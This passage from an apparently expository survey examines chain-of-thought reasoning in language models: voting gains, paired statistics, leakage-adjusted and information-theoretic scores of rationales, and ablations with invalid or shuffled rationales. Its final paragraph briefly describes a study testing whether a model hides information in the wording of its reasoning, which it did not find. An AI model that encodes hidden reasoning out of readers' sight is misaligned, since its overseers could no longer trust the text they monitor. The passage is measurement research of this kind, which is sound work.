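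Hoshino and colleagues tested whether more chains help a model recall facts. They divided MMLU's 57 subjects into symbolic and knowledge groups, guided by how often the questions contained an equals sign. Unlike Sprague and colleagues' division, this one doesn't depend on what the model writes. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Subjects | Direct answering | One chain of thought | Vote over 5 | Vote over 20 |
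|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Symbolic | 75.5 | 90.4 | 91.3 | 91.9 |
| GPT-4o | Knowledge | 85.6 | 87.1 | 87.9 | 88.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | Symbolic | 66.8 | 84.4 | 85.4 | 85.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | Knowledge | 77.2 | 80.6 | 81.7 | 81.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Symbolic | 77.0 | 82.7 | 85.9 | 87.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Knowledge | 80.7 | 79.3 | 79.8 | 81.7 |

A single chain helped much more on the symbolic subjects than on the knowledge subjects, but voting across chains improved on a single chain in both. On the knowledge subjects, Qwen scored 1.4 points below direct answering with one chain and 1 point above it with 20 chains. Hoshino and colleagues found that different chains often gave different plausible justifications for the same factual question. The more the chains agreed, the more likely their answer was to be right, with a correlation of about 0.4.

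For GPT-4o, voting over five chains added 0.7 points on the knowledge subjects and took about five times as much compute as a single chain. The study did not include a vote over direct answers, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from sampling several times. The voting program also discarded a chain if it couldn't find a valid answer in it. Voting may therefore have repaired some formatting failures as well as errors of recall.

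The knowledge group also contains questions that need more than recall. A single chain raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 14.3 points on moral scenarios, where each item combines two questions, and by 12.5 points on high-school statistics. These subjects have 895 and 216 test questions in MMLU, and together they account for about 1.4 of the 1.6 points GPT-4o gained across the group. MedMCQA, a medical exam with almost no symbolic questions, provides better evidence about recall. GPT-4o scored 75.1% on it when answering directly, 76.8% with one chain and 77.7% with a vote over five chains.

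### Unreadable answers, worked examples and easy questions

Differences in answer format can distort accuracy scores when a program does the scoring. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time with either method, but the program can't read a tenth of its direct answers and marks them wrong. The direct score falls to 63%, so chain-of-thought appears to add 7 points when it adds nothing. Among the 600 outputs that people checked for Lei and colleagues, 35 had no text before the answer but did not give the answer in the required format. Researchers should report the share of unreadable answers for each method and check by hand whether those answers were right.

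The worked examples in a prompt can favour one method too, as Wang, Wei and colleagues showed by replacing the human rationales in PaLM's prompts. Larni and colleagues found that the number of examples could reverse the result. In their test, Qwen3.6-27B judged whether each of 800 strings was a palindrome. Thinking raised its accuracy by 3.6 points with no examples, but lowered it by 8.0 points with one example and by 6.6 points with four.

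The examples in the prompts seem to have shown only final answers, which may have suited direct answering better. The model did best with no examples when thinking was on (95.5%) and with four examples when it was off (95.2%), so the difference shrinks to 0.3 percentage points when each method uses its best prompt. Researchers should choose those prompts on a separate set of questions, because otherwise the method with more prompts to choose from has an advantage.

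Easy questions can hide the benefit of chain-of-thought reasoning because the model has few wrong answers to fix. Suppose a chain of thought fixes half of a model's wrong answers and breaks 3% of its right ones. If the model answers 500 of 1,000 questions correctly without it, the chain fixes 250 answers and breaks 15, so accuracy rises by 23.5 percentage points. On an easier set of 1,000 where the model already gets 950 right, the chain fixes 25 answers and breaks about 29 at the same rates, so accuracy falls slightly.

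Larni and colleagues found that Gemma4-31B did almost equally well with thinking on and off on four tasks, but this result is hard to interpret because the model's scores were already near the maximum. Harder versions of those tasks would be a better test. It also helps to report how many wrong answers the chain of thought corrected and how many right answers it changed to wrong ones.

### Fifty changed answers and a 4-point gain

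Those two numbers can also be used to judge how uncertain a gain is. Suppose a model answers 250 questions with both methods, and the rationale fixes 30 wrong answers and breaks 20 right ones. The gain is 4 points, although 50 answers switched between right and wrong.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the uncertainty from the difference on each question. A question counts as +1 if the rationale fixed the answer, −1 if it broke it and 0 otherwise. With f answers fixed, b broken and n questions in total,

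gain = (f − b) / n

standard error = √[((f + b) / n − gain²) / n].

In the example, the standard error is √[(0.20 − 0.0016) / 250], or about 2.8 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the gain, from −1.5 to 9.5 points, so the rationale could be slightly harmful or very helpful. Even if it were as likely to fix an answer as to break one, 50 changes would split 30 to 20 or more unevenly about 20% of the time.

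The two accuracies alone give a less precise result. If they were 60% and 64%, and a reader treated them as coming from separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference would be 4.3 points. Pairing the answers by question reduces it because some questions are hard and others easy with either method, and comparing the methods on the same question cancels out this variation.

Miller also gives a formula for the number of questions a study needs:

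n = (1.96 + z)² · v / δ²,

where δ is the true gain, v is the variance of the differences and z depends on how likely the study should be to detect the gain. For a 2-point gain with a fifth of the answers still changing, v is about 0.20. With z = 0, the formula gives about 1,900 questions, which is enough for an observed gain of 2 points to have a confidence interval just above zero. But when the true gain is 2 points, about half of all such studies will observe a smaller one. An 80% chance of detecting it requires z = 0.84 and about 3,900 questions. GSM8K's test set has only 1,319. With 250 questions, a study has an 80% chance of detecting only gains of about 8 points or more.

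Many published studies are probably too small to reliably detect effects of the size they claim. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for paired comparisons, cites research showing this problem with many standard language test sets.

A small study can still be conclusive if nearly all the answers that change do so in the same direction. In the palindrome test with four examples, Larni and colleagues report an odds ratio of 27.5, meaning that thinking made 27.5 times as many right answers wrong as wrong answers right. Given the 6.6-point loss on 800 items, this implies that 55 answers became wrong and 2 became right. The standard error is only 0.9 points, so the loss is very unlikely to be due to chance.

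These formulas assume that the questions are independent. Questions about the same passage often are not, because a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. On DROP, a reading benchmark, Miller found that accounting for this dependence tripled the standard error.

Some of the 50 changes may also be unrelated to the rationale, because a model that samples its output can give different answers to the same prompt. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates this variation from the variation due to the choice of questions. In paired comparisons, the variation between repeated answers was usually the larger of the two, and averaging several answers per question reduces it. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest statistically significant difference fell from 11 points to 8 with pairing, and to between 2 and 4 when answers were also averaged.

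Averaging could also make it easier to tell whether the 2-point gain is real. If half of the variance comes from differences between repeated answers to the same question, collecting ten answers per question with each method would reduce the required number of questions from 3,900 to about 2,200.

### Average accuracy and consistency

Asking a model the same question repeatedly can also show whether it becomes more accurate but less consistent. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, a Wharton School report, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked eight models 198 difficult science questions from GPQA Diamond, repeating each question 25 times with each prompt. One prompt told the model to answer directly without any explanation or thinking, and another told it to think step by step.

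Five of the models had no built-in reasoning. The step-by-step prompt generally raised their average accuracy, by 13.5 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The smallest gain, 4.4 points for GPT-4o mini, was not statistically significant. When Meincke and colleagues counted only the questions that a model got right in all 25 trials, Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved by 10.1 points and GPT-4o did not change significantly, but the other three models did worse, with Gemini 1.5 Pro losing 17.2 points.

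A model's average accuracy can rise while the number of questions it answers correctly in every trial falls. Suppose a model answering directly always gets an easy question right and gets a hard one right 10% of the time. With a chain of thought, it gets the easy question right 97% of the time and the hard one 50% of the time. Its average rises from 55% to 73.5%, but its chance of getting the easy question right in all 25 trials falls from 100% to 47% (0.97²⁵). Voting would correct nearly all of the new errors on the easy question, but the model would have to generate several chains per answer.

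These five models took 35% to 600% longer to respond to the step-by-step prompt than to the direct one, an increase of about 5 to 15 seconds. The three models with built-in reasoning took 20% to 80% longer. Average accuracy rose by 2.9 points for o3-mini and 3.1 for o4-mini, but fell by 3.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Because these three models are built to reason before they answer, the comparison mainly shows the effect of asking them to reason more.

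In a third condition, Meincke and colleagues gave the models no instruction about how to answer and no required format, and most responses still included brief reasoning. The gain over forced direct answers therefore overstates what a user would get by adding "think step by step" to an ordinary question.

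## How much usable information does a rationale hold beyond the question?

A gain near zero can mean that the rationales were poor or that the model could already answer without them. To tell these cases apart, researchers score the rationales by showing them to a second model and measuring how much they help it predict the answer.

### Can a second model predict the answer?

*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) bases its measure on simulatability, which is how well an observer can predict a model's outputs. For the observer, the researchers trained T5-Base, a small Google language model, to predict the answers of the model that wrote the explanations. A good explanation should make these predictions more accurate.

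High accuracy alone is weak evidence that an explanation is informative, though, because the observer may be able to guess the answer from the question, or the explanation may give it away, a problem called label leakage. For example, one CommonsenseQA question asks what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to, with the options "passing out", "death" and "exhaustion". A model explained that if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted. An observer can pick "exhaustion" from that sentence without reading the question.

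Such leakage is normal. T5 could predict the answer from the explanation alone for about 85% of the human explanations in CoS-E and 97% of those in e-SNLI. Hase and colleagues don't treat this as a fault, but they want to know what else an explanation contributes. They therefore have T5 predict each answer from the question alone, from the explanation alone and from both. An explanation counts as leaking if T5 is right with the explanation alone. The improvement on an item is 1 if adding the explanation to the question turns a wrong prediction into a right one, −1 if it does the reverse, and 0 otherwise. Leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) gives the two groups of explanations equal weight:

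LAS = ½ × (mean improvement for leaking explanations + mean improvement for the rest).

Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak the answer and raise T5's accuracy from 80% to 100%, while the other ten lower it from 60% to 50%. Overall accuracy rises by 17 points, but LAS is only 5 because it weights the two groups equally: (20 − 10) / 2.

The table shows T5's percent accuracy when given both the question and the explanation, and LAS in points with its 95% confidence interval. Hase and colleagues also used T5 for the models that wrote explanations.

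| Source of the explanations | CommonsenseQA, accuracy | CommonsenseQA, LAS | e-SNLI, accuracy | e-SNLI, LAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90.1 | 14.7 ± 3.8 | 98.4 | 4.3 ± 2.0 |
| Model that explains, then predicts | 82.2 | 3.8 ± 1.8 | 93.9 | 0.6 ± 0.9 |
| Model that predicts, then explains | 92.3 | −1.3 ± 4.0 | 100.0 | 4.3 ± 4.1 |
| Model that explains every option, then picks one | 88.5 | 10.3 ± 3.4 | 99.8 | 6.7 ± 4.5 |

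On CommonsenseQA, the predict-then-explain model's explanations gave T5 its highest accuracy, but their LAS was indistinguishable from zero. Explanations from the explain-then-predict model, which comes closest to a chain of thought, helped slightly on CommonsenseQA and had no detectable effect on e-SNLI, partly because they tended to leak when T5 could already guess the answer from the question. These were small models trained to imitate human explanations, so the results may not hold for larger models' chains of thought.

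People seem to rate explanations higher when they leak the answer. Crowd workers rated explanations for 200 items from each dataset, and their ratings did not follow LAS. The best predictor of a high rating was whether T5 could work out the answer from the explanation alone.

LAS only partly adjusts for leakage. When an explanation leaks, T5 can usually get the item right, so the improvement in that group mostly reflects how often T5 fails with the question alone. The non-leaking group can also be tiny and still have a large effect, as on e-SNLI, where about 3% of the human explanations determine half of the score. If every explanation leaks, LAS is undefined.

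*RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested LAS on ECQA, a later collection of human explanations for CommonsenseQA. The human explanations scored 0.37 (37 points), while a sentence that only stated the answer scored 0.51 (51 points).

### Usable information as a difference of two entropies

LAS measures only whether the observer's prediction is right. An explanation that raises the probability of the right answer from 0.55 to 0.99 doesn't change the score, because the observer would have chosen that answer anyway. Usable information takes the probabilities into account, so it reflects the increase.

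Xu and colleagues define it for a class of predictors V, such as all the versions of T5 that training could produce. Let B be a baseline text, R a rationale and Y the answer, and let f[b](y) be the probability that a predictor f gives to answer y after reading b. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average surprisal that any predictor in the class can achieve:

H_V(Y|B) = min over f in V of the average of −log f[b](y).

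Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, extended the theory to measure what one text adds to another. The conditional usable information in R is the difference between two such entropies:

I_V(R→Y|B) = H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B,R).

Both terms include the baseline, so the second predictor reads it together with the rationale. It needs both because a rationale may be useful only alongside the question. For example, if the question is whether a pear would sink in water and the rationale is only "a pear has a density of about 0.6 g/cm³", the two texts together settle the answer. But a predictor that reads only the rationale has no access to the question, so it might do worse than one that reads only the question. Subtracting one score from the other would then make the rationale look useless.

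Hewitt and colleagues found a milder version of this problem when they measured how well the layers of ELMo, an older language model, predict parts of speech. The baseline was the model's representation of each word without its context. The second contextual layer alone improved on this baseline by 0.16 bits, but the layer and the baseline together improved on it by 0.20 bits.

If V contains every possible predictor, the formula becomes ordinary conditional mutual information, which is zero for the correct answer when a fixed model writes the rationale from the question alone. If V is a limited class, the value can be positive but not negative, because the best predictor in the class can ignore the rationale. The score for a single question can be negative, since a rationale that helps on average may still mislead on that question. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes this for the unconditional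 version.

### REV and the vacuous rationale

*REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) used this formula to score rationales against a vacuous baseline rationale. When the question is where to keep mushrooms fresh and the answer is "refrigerator", the baseline is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." A rationale should score well only if it adds information beyond that sentence.

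They fine-tuned two copies of T5 Large to predict the answer, using correct answers and human rationales as training data. One copy, g′, reads only the vacuous sentence b. The other, g, reads the vacuous sentence and the rationale r. The score for answer y is

REV = ln g[r,b](y) − ln g′[b](y).

If the answer has a probability of 0.5 with the baseline and 0.9 with the rationale, the score is ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.59. A rationale that leaves the probability at 0.5 scores 0, and one that lowers it to 0.2 scores −0.92. The score for a dataset is the average over its items.

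The table gives these averages for human rationales and for rationales from a fine-tuned T5 Large. Each QuaRTz question is about how one quantity affects another and comes with a statement of the relevant general fact, which serves as the human rationale.

| Dataset | Human rationale | Model told the correct answer | Model predicts, then explains | Model explains, then predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
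| QuaRTz | 1.39 | 1.37 | 1.34 | 1.02 |
| ECQA | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| CoS-E | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| e-SNLI | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Exponentiating a dataset's average score gives the geometric mean of the factors by which human rationales multiplied the probability of the answer. This mean was about 4 on QuaRTz (e^1.39), 2.2 on ECQA, 1.3 on CoS-E and 1.1 on e-SNLI. QuaRTz probably scores highest because its rationales supply a fact that the question leaves out.

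ECQA and CoS-E contain explanations for questions from the same benchmark, so the large gap between them must come mainly from the explanations. Hase and colleagues had avoided version 1.1 of CoS-E because about 20% of its explanations are duplicates from a small set unrelated to the question. Chen and colleagues used version 1.11 and also describe its rationales as poor. They attribute the low score on e-SNLI to rationales that follow a template such as "A implies B".

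Explain-then-predict had the lowest score on every dataset. But in that condition the researchers made the model choose among the given options after writing its rationale, and they expected this to weaken the link between the rationale and the answer. The low scores may therefore come partly from rationales that don't match the answers they are paired with.

Crowd workers judged how much the rationale added beyond the question and answer for 230 ECQA items. Their judgments put the four kinds of rationale in the same order as the REV scores did. Chen and colleagues also took 250 answers and replaced the rationale for each with an irrelevant general statement that mentioned the answer. The average REV score fell from 1.14 to 0.26, but some of the statements still scored well. For a question about where to put a car near your house, "Driveways are located in cars" scored 0.43, close to the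 0.48 for the human explanation.

### Informative about the model's answer, uninformative about the truth

Chen and colleagues also scored chains of thought for CommonsenseQA, where writing a rationale had made little difference to accuracy or reduced it. GPT-3 (text-davinci-002) chains averaged 0.92, and 77% of the model's answers were correct. LaMDA chains averaged 0.99, although only 59% of its answers were correct. Both models' chains scored about the same whether the answer was right or wrong.

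This is possible because y in the REV formula is whatever the model answered. A rationale that argues for a wrong answer makes that answer easier to predict, so it gets a positive score. One test shows this by adding random noise to a model's representation of a question about what happens if you do housework all day. Without noise, the model correctly answered "get tired", and its rationale scored 1.36. With a lot of noise, it answered "backache", and its rationale, which explained the word as an inability to move straight ahead or straight back, scored 1.33.

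An ideal predictor learns nothing about the correct answer from a chain of thought, but it can learn something about the model's answer. The model samples the chain's tokens randomly, and the chain shows the results of that sampling, which help determine the answer the model reaches.

The score measures information about the truth only if y, the answer being scored, is the correct answer. In an invented example, an evaluator gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 before reading a rationale, 0.9 after reading one that supports the correct answer, and 0.05 after reading one that supports a wrong answer. The two rationales score ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.59 and ln(0.05/0.5) = −2.30. If 77% of the rationales support the correct answer, the average score is −0.08, and if 59% do, it is −0.60. If y were the model's own answer instead, both sets of rationales could average 0.59.

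The negative averages arise because this evaluator relies too heavily on the rationales. An evaluator trained on human rationales learns that they nearly always support the right answer, and nothing in that training teaches it to rely less on text written by a model. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* points out that, strictly speaking, an average over data from a different distribution than the training data is not usable information. Chen and colleagues trained their evaluators on human rationales, so their scores for chains of thought also only approximate usable information. An evaluator trained on LaMDA's chains could learn to rely on them less.

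Chen and colleagues suggest that their result partly explains why chains of thought help so little on CommonsenseQA, because the rationales support the models' answers but can't guarantee that those answers are correct. This explanation is reasonable, but REV scores can't establish it, because a model whose accuracy rose from 40% to 77% with reasoning could produce the same scores as one that reached 77% without it.

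### When the baseline already contains the answer

Jiang and colleagues object that REV's baseline, the vacuous sentence, includes the answer, so an evaluator that reads it may have almost no uncertainty left for a rationale to remove. If the evaluator gives the answer a probability of 0.92 from the baseline alone, no rationale can score above −ln 0.92, or about 0.08. Human rationales average about 0.08 on e-SNLI, where the vacuous sentence states the label in words such as "implies" or "contradicts". Their low score may therefore reflect the baseline as much as the quality of the explanations.

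On questions with varied answers the problem is different. "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator" contains the answer but doesn't mark it, and the evaluator doesn't see the question separately. A text that shows which part of the sentence the question asks about could score well without explaining anything. This may be why Jiang and colleagues got a REV score of 0.44 for a "rationale" that only restated the question. They don't name the dataset for this test, but they raise it while discussing ECQA, where human rationales scored 0.28 in their version of REV. (The human rationales scored 0.79 in the original study, which used a larger evaluator, so scores from different evaluators aren't comparable.)

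Their alternative, RORA, uses the question as the baseline and tries to make the evaluator ignore words that give away the answer. It has three steps.

1. A very simple model learns to guess the answer from the rationale alone. It is too simple to follow the reasoning, so the words it relies on most are likely to be leaks.
2. A second model rewrites those words to suit each possible answer in turn. A rationale that ends "the answer is True" gets another version that ends "the answer is False", while the correct answer attached to it stays the same. Most other words remain unchanged.
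3. An evaluator learns to predict the correct answer from the question and every version of the rationale. A penalty in training pushes it towards a rule that works equally well on all the versions, so it can't rely on the rewritten words.

The score is the log probability this evaluator gives the correct answer, minus the log probability given by a model that reads only the question. Deleting the suspect words would not be enough, because the gap left behind can be a clue. For instance, a gap before a verb may show that the missing word was "not".

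Jiang and colleagues tested the method on StrategyQA, using lists of relevant facts as the human rationales. The last column of the table uses the question as the baseline but leaves out all three steps.

| Text | RORA | REV | Question as baseline, no correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written facts | 0.115 | −0.038 | 0.121 |
| The facts, then the answer | 0.119 | 0.145 | 0.673 |
| Question and answer restated | 0.043 | −0.005 | 0.505 |
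| The answer only | 0.038 | 0.147 | 0.673 |

Without RORA's correction, stating the answer scores 0.673, close to ln 2 (about 0.69), the most any text can add when two answers start out equally likely. With the correction, adding the answer to the facts hardly changes the score, and the answer alone scores about a third as much as the facts. REV scores the answer alone higher than the facts.

RORA scores also matched human ratings more closely than REV scores did. Crowd workers rated rationales that four language models had written for 229 StrategyQA questions. Their ratings correlated at 0.36 with RORA scores and 0.05 with REV scores. Still, 0.36 is modest, and the rationales were not chains of thought because the models had been given the answers.

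The correction doesn't remove all leakage. On ECQA, a sentence that restated the question and the answer still scored 0.33 under RORA, about a quarter of the 1.30 for human rationales. The method also doesn't check whether a rationale is true. Its results depend on the strength of the penalty, and when Jiang and colleagues made the penalty very large, the evaluator ignored useful words too and the scores fell towards zero.

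It is also unclear how RORA would treat a calculation, since Jiang and colleagues tested only commonsense questions. In "48 + 24 = 72", the number 72 is both the last step of the reasoning and the answer. An evaluator that ignored 72 could still use "48 + 24", but if an earlier line of the chain also contained the answer, there would be no clean way to separate reasoning from leakage.

### Measuring uncertainty after each step

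For mathematics, Guo scored each step of a solution separately, instead of giving the whole text one score. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B wrote solutions to nearly 5,000 problems from MATH, and Guo split each solution into steps. Another model, Qwen3-8B, acted as an inspector. It read the problem and the first k steps, and was then fed the correct answer one token at a time. At each position in the answer, Guo calculated the entropy of the inspector's prediction for the next token, and averaged these values to get H_k. The contribution of step k is

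H_(k−1) − H_k,

so a step counts as useful if it makes the inspector less uncertain. Because solutions differ in length, Guo stretched or compressed each series to a common number of steps before averaging.

The entropy fell steadily on correct chains, but on chains that ended in a wrong answer it stayed flat or rose in the subjects where the models did worst. In the easier subjects it sometimes fell on wrong chains too, but it remained higher than on correct ones. Wrong chains were also longer, which doesn't show that length causes errors, since hard problems can lead to both long solutions and wrong answers. Guo suggests using the pattern to drop unpromising chains when a model samples several.

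For human solutions, the curve instead fell sharply in the first few steps and changed little afterwards. Guo takes this to mean that people narrow down the possible answers early, while models work towards the answer gradually. But the people who wrote these reference solutions could plan them already knowing the answer. The solutions have also been public since 2021, so some may have been in the inspector's training data, which could let it predict the answer after a few lines.

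A more basic problem with entropy is that it measures how certain the inspector is, regardless of whether it favors the right answer. Suppose the first of three possible answers is correct, and a step changes their probabilities from 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 to 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05. Entropy falls from 1.09 to 0.39, which looks like progress, but the surprisal of the correct answer rises from 0.92 to 3.00 (using natural logarithms).

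Usable information depends on surprisal, which Guo also measured, under the name cross-entropy. It levelled off along the chain and did not consistently separate correct chains from wrong ones. It was often lower on wrong chains, meaning that the correct answer was more probable. This is strange, because a chain that supports a wrong answer should make the correct one less likely. Until someone explains this, the falling entropy is better evidence that correct chains make the inspector confident than that they give it the answer.

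Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026), in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, examined when falling entropy accompanies progress towards the correct answer. They stopped each model at several points in its own chain of thought and sampled many continuations to estimate the probability of each final answer. They then correlated the entropy of these probabilities with the surprisal of the correct answer across these points. A positive correlation means the correct answer tends to become more probable as the probabilities concentrate on fewer answers. The table compares models trained only on large amounts of text ("base") with versions trained further to follow instructions ("tuned").

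| Model | GSM8K, base | GSM8K, tuned | MATH, base | MATH, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.32 | 0.76 | −0.39 | 0.49 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.30 | 0.64 | −0.62 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.68 | 0.74 | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.29 | 0.73 |

The base versions of Llama and Gemma tended to become more certain as the correct answer became less probable, and further training reversed this. On GSM8K, the Qwen models tended to become more certain as the correct answer became more probable, even without further training. On the harder MATH problems, the tuned Qwen2.5-3B showed no relationship between certainty and the correct answer's probability. Guo's inspector also had further training, which makes its entropy more likely to track that probability, but it read other models' chains, which these experiments did not test.

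A small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs had one of the highest values on GSM8K (0.80) and the lowest of all sixteen models on MATH (−0.77). The low MATH value may mean that the model became more confident in wrong answers. It could also be a result of how the experiment limited response length and counted all unreadable outputs as the same extra answer. If the model's long reasoning reached the limit in most samples, it would have appeared nearly certain even though most of its responses contained no answer.

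## Which part of the rationale produces the gain?

Scores for usable information apply to a rationale as a whole. To find out which part raises accuracy, researchers change one property at a time, such as the logic of the steps or their order, and measure how much of the gain remains.

### Worked examples with invalid reasoning

*Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Wang, Min and colleagues, 2022) took the eight worked arithmetic examples from Wei and colleagues and rewrote them so that the reasoning no longer made sense. In one example, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The original rationale adds 32 and 42 to get 74, then subtracts 35 to get 39. The invalid version starts with the 10 extra chocolates the sister has, adds 35 to get 45, then subtracts 6, which appears nowhere in the problem, to get the same 39.

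Two other versions used incoherent or irrelevant examples. In the incoherent examples, the researchers shuffled the numbers and phrases so that steps came before the ones they depended on. In the irrelevant examples, they substituted numbers and phrases from elsewhere, so that the rationale for a question about Leah's chocolates discussed the length of Patricia's hair. The table gives percent accuracy on 800 GSM8K problems. Flan-PaLM is a version of PaLM that Google had trained on chains of thought for arithmetic and factual questions.

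| Worked examples in the prompt | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 | PaLM | Flan-PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 15.4 | 15.2 | 15.0 | 21.8 |
| Valid rationales | 48.5 | 54.5 | 37.0 | 63.8 |
| Invalid rationales | 39.5 | 51.5 | 31.8 | 64.4 |
| Incoherent rationales | 23.1 | 31.0 | 24.1 | 64.2 |
| Irrelevant rationales | 11.0 | 16.2 | 16.4 | 64.5 |

According to the paper's summary, invalid reasoning keeps over 80–90% of the performance of a chain of thought. For text-davinci-002 on GSM8K, the figure is 81% (39.5 / 48.5), but the model solved 15.4% of the problems without any rationale. Invalid reasoning kept 73% of the gain over that baseline (24.1 of 33.1 points), compared with 76% for PaLM and 92% for text-davinci-003.

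The 9-point drop for text-davinci-002 is also larger than chance would explain. Valid and invalid examples led to different results on 196 problems, and the model did better with the valid ones on 134 of them. The standard error of the difference is 1.7 points by Miller's formula.

Wang and colleagues altered only the examples, and the model still wrote its own rationale for each test problem. They found these rationales indistinguishable from ordinary ones, and nearly all the correct answers followed from valid steps, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can reach right answers through bad reasoning. The model could apparently solve such problems already, and the examples mainly prompted it to write out relevant steps in order. Flan-PaLM did equally well even with irrelevant examples, presumably because it had already been trained to do this.

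Accuracy fell when the examples disrupted the model's own reasoning. Given irrelevant examples, text-davinci-002 wrote rationales that had nothing to do with the question in 15 of the 20 cases the researchers read, and many were about recurring subjects such as cats and dogs. The model derived 43.9% of the intermediate numbers in the reference solutions with valid examples, 39.8% with invalid ones, 25.2% with incoherent ones and 9.6% with irrelevant ones. Accuracy fell in the same order, which suggests that the gain comes from what the model writes about the problem it is given.

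Irrelevance may not explain the whole fall to 11.0%, though. Replacing the numbers also changed the answers in the examples, so the question about Leah's chocolates had the answer 21 instead of 39. When the researchers replaced only the phrases and kept the numbers and answers, text-davinci-002 scored 32.8%.

### Shuffled sentences and shuffled words

In *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, Wang and Wei (2026) had one model write a complete rationale, changed its text, and then had a model read the altered version and give the final answer. They used eight setups, labelled A to H, with models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families. Some setups used the same model to write and read the rationale, and others used two different models.

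They compared five conditions: no rationale, the full rationale, the rationale with its sentences shuffled, the rationale with blocks of three words shuffled but the order within each block intact, and the rationale with all its words shuffled. The main tests used three multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU-Pro, LogiQA (logical reasoning) and MedQA (medical exams), with 1,500 examples per condition. They later added GSM8K and a set of hard problems from MATH. The table gives accuracy in percent for two of the setups.

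| Benchmark and setup | No rationale | Shuffled words | Three-word blocks | Shuffled sentences | Full rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, A | 49.8 | 66.3 | 75.9 | 79.2 | 79.7 |
| MMLU-Pro, H | 28.0 | 50.5 | 67.4 | 80.2 | 82.9 |
| MedQA, A | 74.1 | 83.6 | 86.6 | 87.5 | 87.7 |
| MedQA, H | 50.1 | 64.9 | 79.4 | 90.5 | 91.5 |
| MATH-Hard, A | 12.0 | 33.3 | 57.8 | 68.8 | 70.7 |
| MATH-Hard, H | 7.3 | 28.3 | 43.7 | 79.7 | 76.7 |

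Shuffling the sentences made little difference in any of the eight setups, so the reading model doesn't need the steps in their original order. Order may still matter when a model writes a rationale, because the writing model produced each sentence with the earlier ones in its context. In the problem about Natalia's clips, the reading model can use 48 / 2 = 24 and 48 + 24 = 72 in either order, but the writing model needed the 24 before it could write the second equation.

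The experiment with worked examples is better evidence about the steps a model writes itself. When Wang, Min and colleagues shuffled only the phrases in their examples, text-davinci-002 wrote its own steps in a confused order in 14 of the 20 rationales they checked. Its accuracy on GSM8K fell to 25.8%, losing about two-thirds of the gain from chain-of-thought reasoning.

Good performance on shuffled sentences also doesn't show that the model ignores the logic of the argument, because it may be reconstructing that argument. A transformer can attend to any earlier sentence regardless of its position, and most sentences in a rationale make clear what they depend on.

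This is much harder when the words are in random order, yet shuffled words still provided over half of the gain in setup A on MMLU-Pro (16.5 of 29.9 points). Shuffled three-word blocks provided 87%. Word order mattered more on the hard mathematics problems. In setup H, shuffled words provided 30% of the gain and shuffled three-word blocks provided 52%.

The gain does not seem to come mainly from the reader copying an answer stated in the rationale. Wang and Wei tested this in setup C by deleting every sentence that declared an answer. Accuracy did not change significantly on MMLU-Pro or MedQA, and it changed by only about half a point on LogiQA. Accuracy declined smoothly as they cut more from the end of the rationale, which suggests that no final passage was decisive. When they replaced words from the correct option with words from a wrong one in the rationale, the reader chose that wrong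 option only 6–8% of the time.

These checks do not rule out a subtler kind of copying in mathematics. The answer to an open-ended problem is often one of the numbers in the rationale, and a model given the words in random order might pick out that number because it appears several times or next to a word like "total". This could explain some of the rise from 12.0% to 33.3% in setup A.

Wang and Wei conclude that a fixed rationale helps mainly through its words and the short phrases they form, which prompt relevant associations in the model reading it. But a three-word phrase can also state the result of a step, such as "24 in May". A model that picks up this result doesn't have to calculate it, even if the rest of the argument is unreadable. The experiments don't separate the two explanations, and both could be true.

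The quality of the rationale matters. Setups E and H seem to use the same reading model, since its scores without a rationale are almost identical on MMLU-Pro (27.9% and 28.0%) and the same on MedQA (50.1%). With the full rationale, the reading model scored 62.2% on MMLU-Pro in setup E and 82.9% in setup H. If the reading model is the same, the difference of about 20 points must come from what the writing models put in their rationales.

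### Extra tokens without any reasoning

Another hypothesis is that a rationale helps because the model does more computation before it answers, and that the content hardly matters. Wang and Wei's results count against this, because Wikipedia passages on the same topic and of about the same length as the rationales produced almost no gain.

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested the hypothesis more directly in an earlier study, *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They replaced the chains of thought of a 175-billion-parameter model with rows of dots and had it answer multiple-choice questions from eight benchmarks. They varied the number of dots from zero to the length of the longest of 100 chains that the model had written for each question. Accuracy did not rise on any benchmark, and it fell slightly on two.

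The model might also hide useful information in its choice of words or punctuation, so that the text helps it in a way no human reader could see. In a test of this possibility, a language model reworded the beginning of each chain without seeing the question, and the original model then continued from the reworded text and answered. If the wording had carried hidden information, accuracy should have fallen, but it stayed about the same on almost all the benchmarks.

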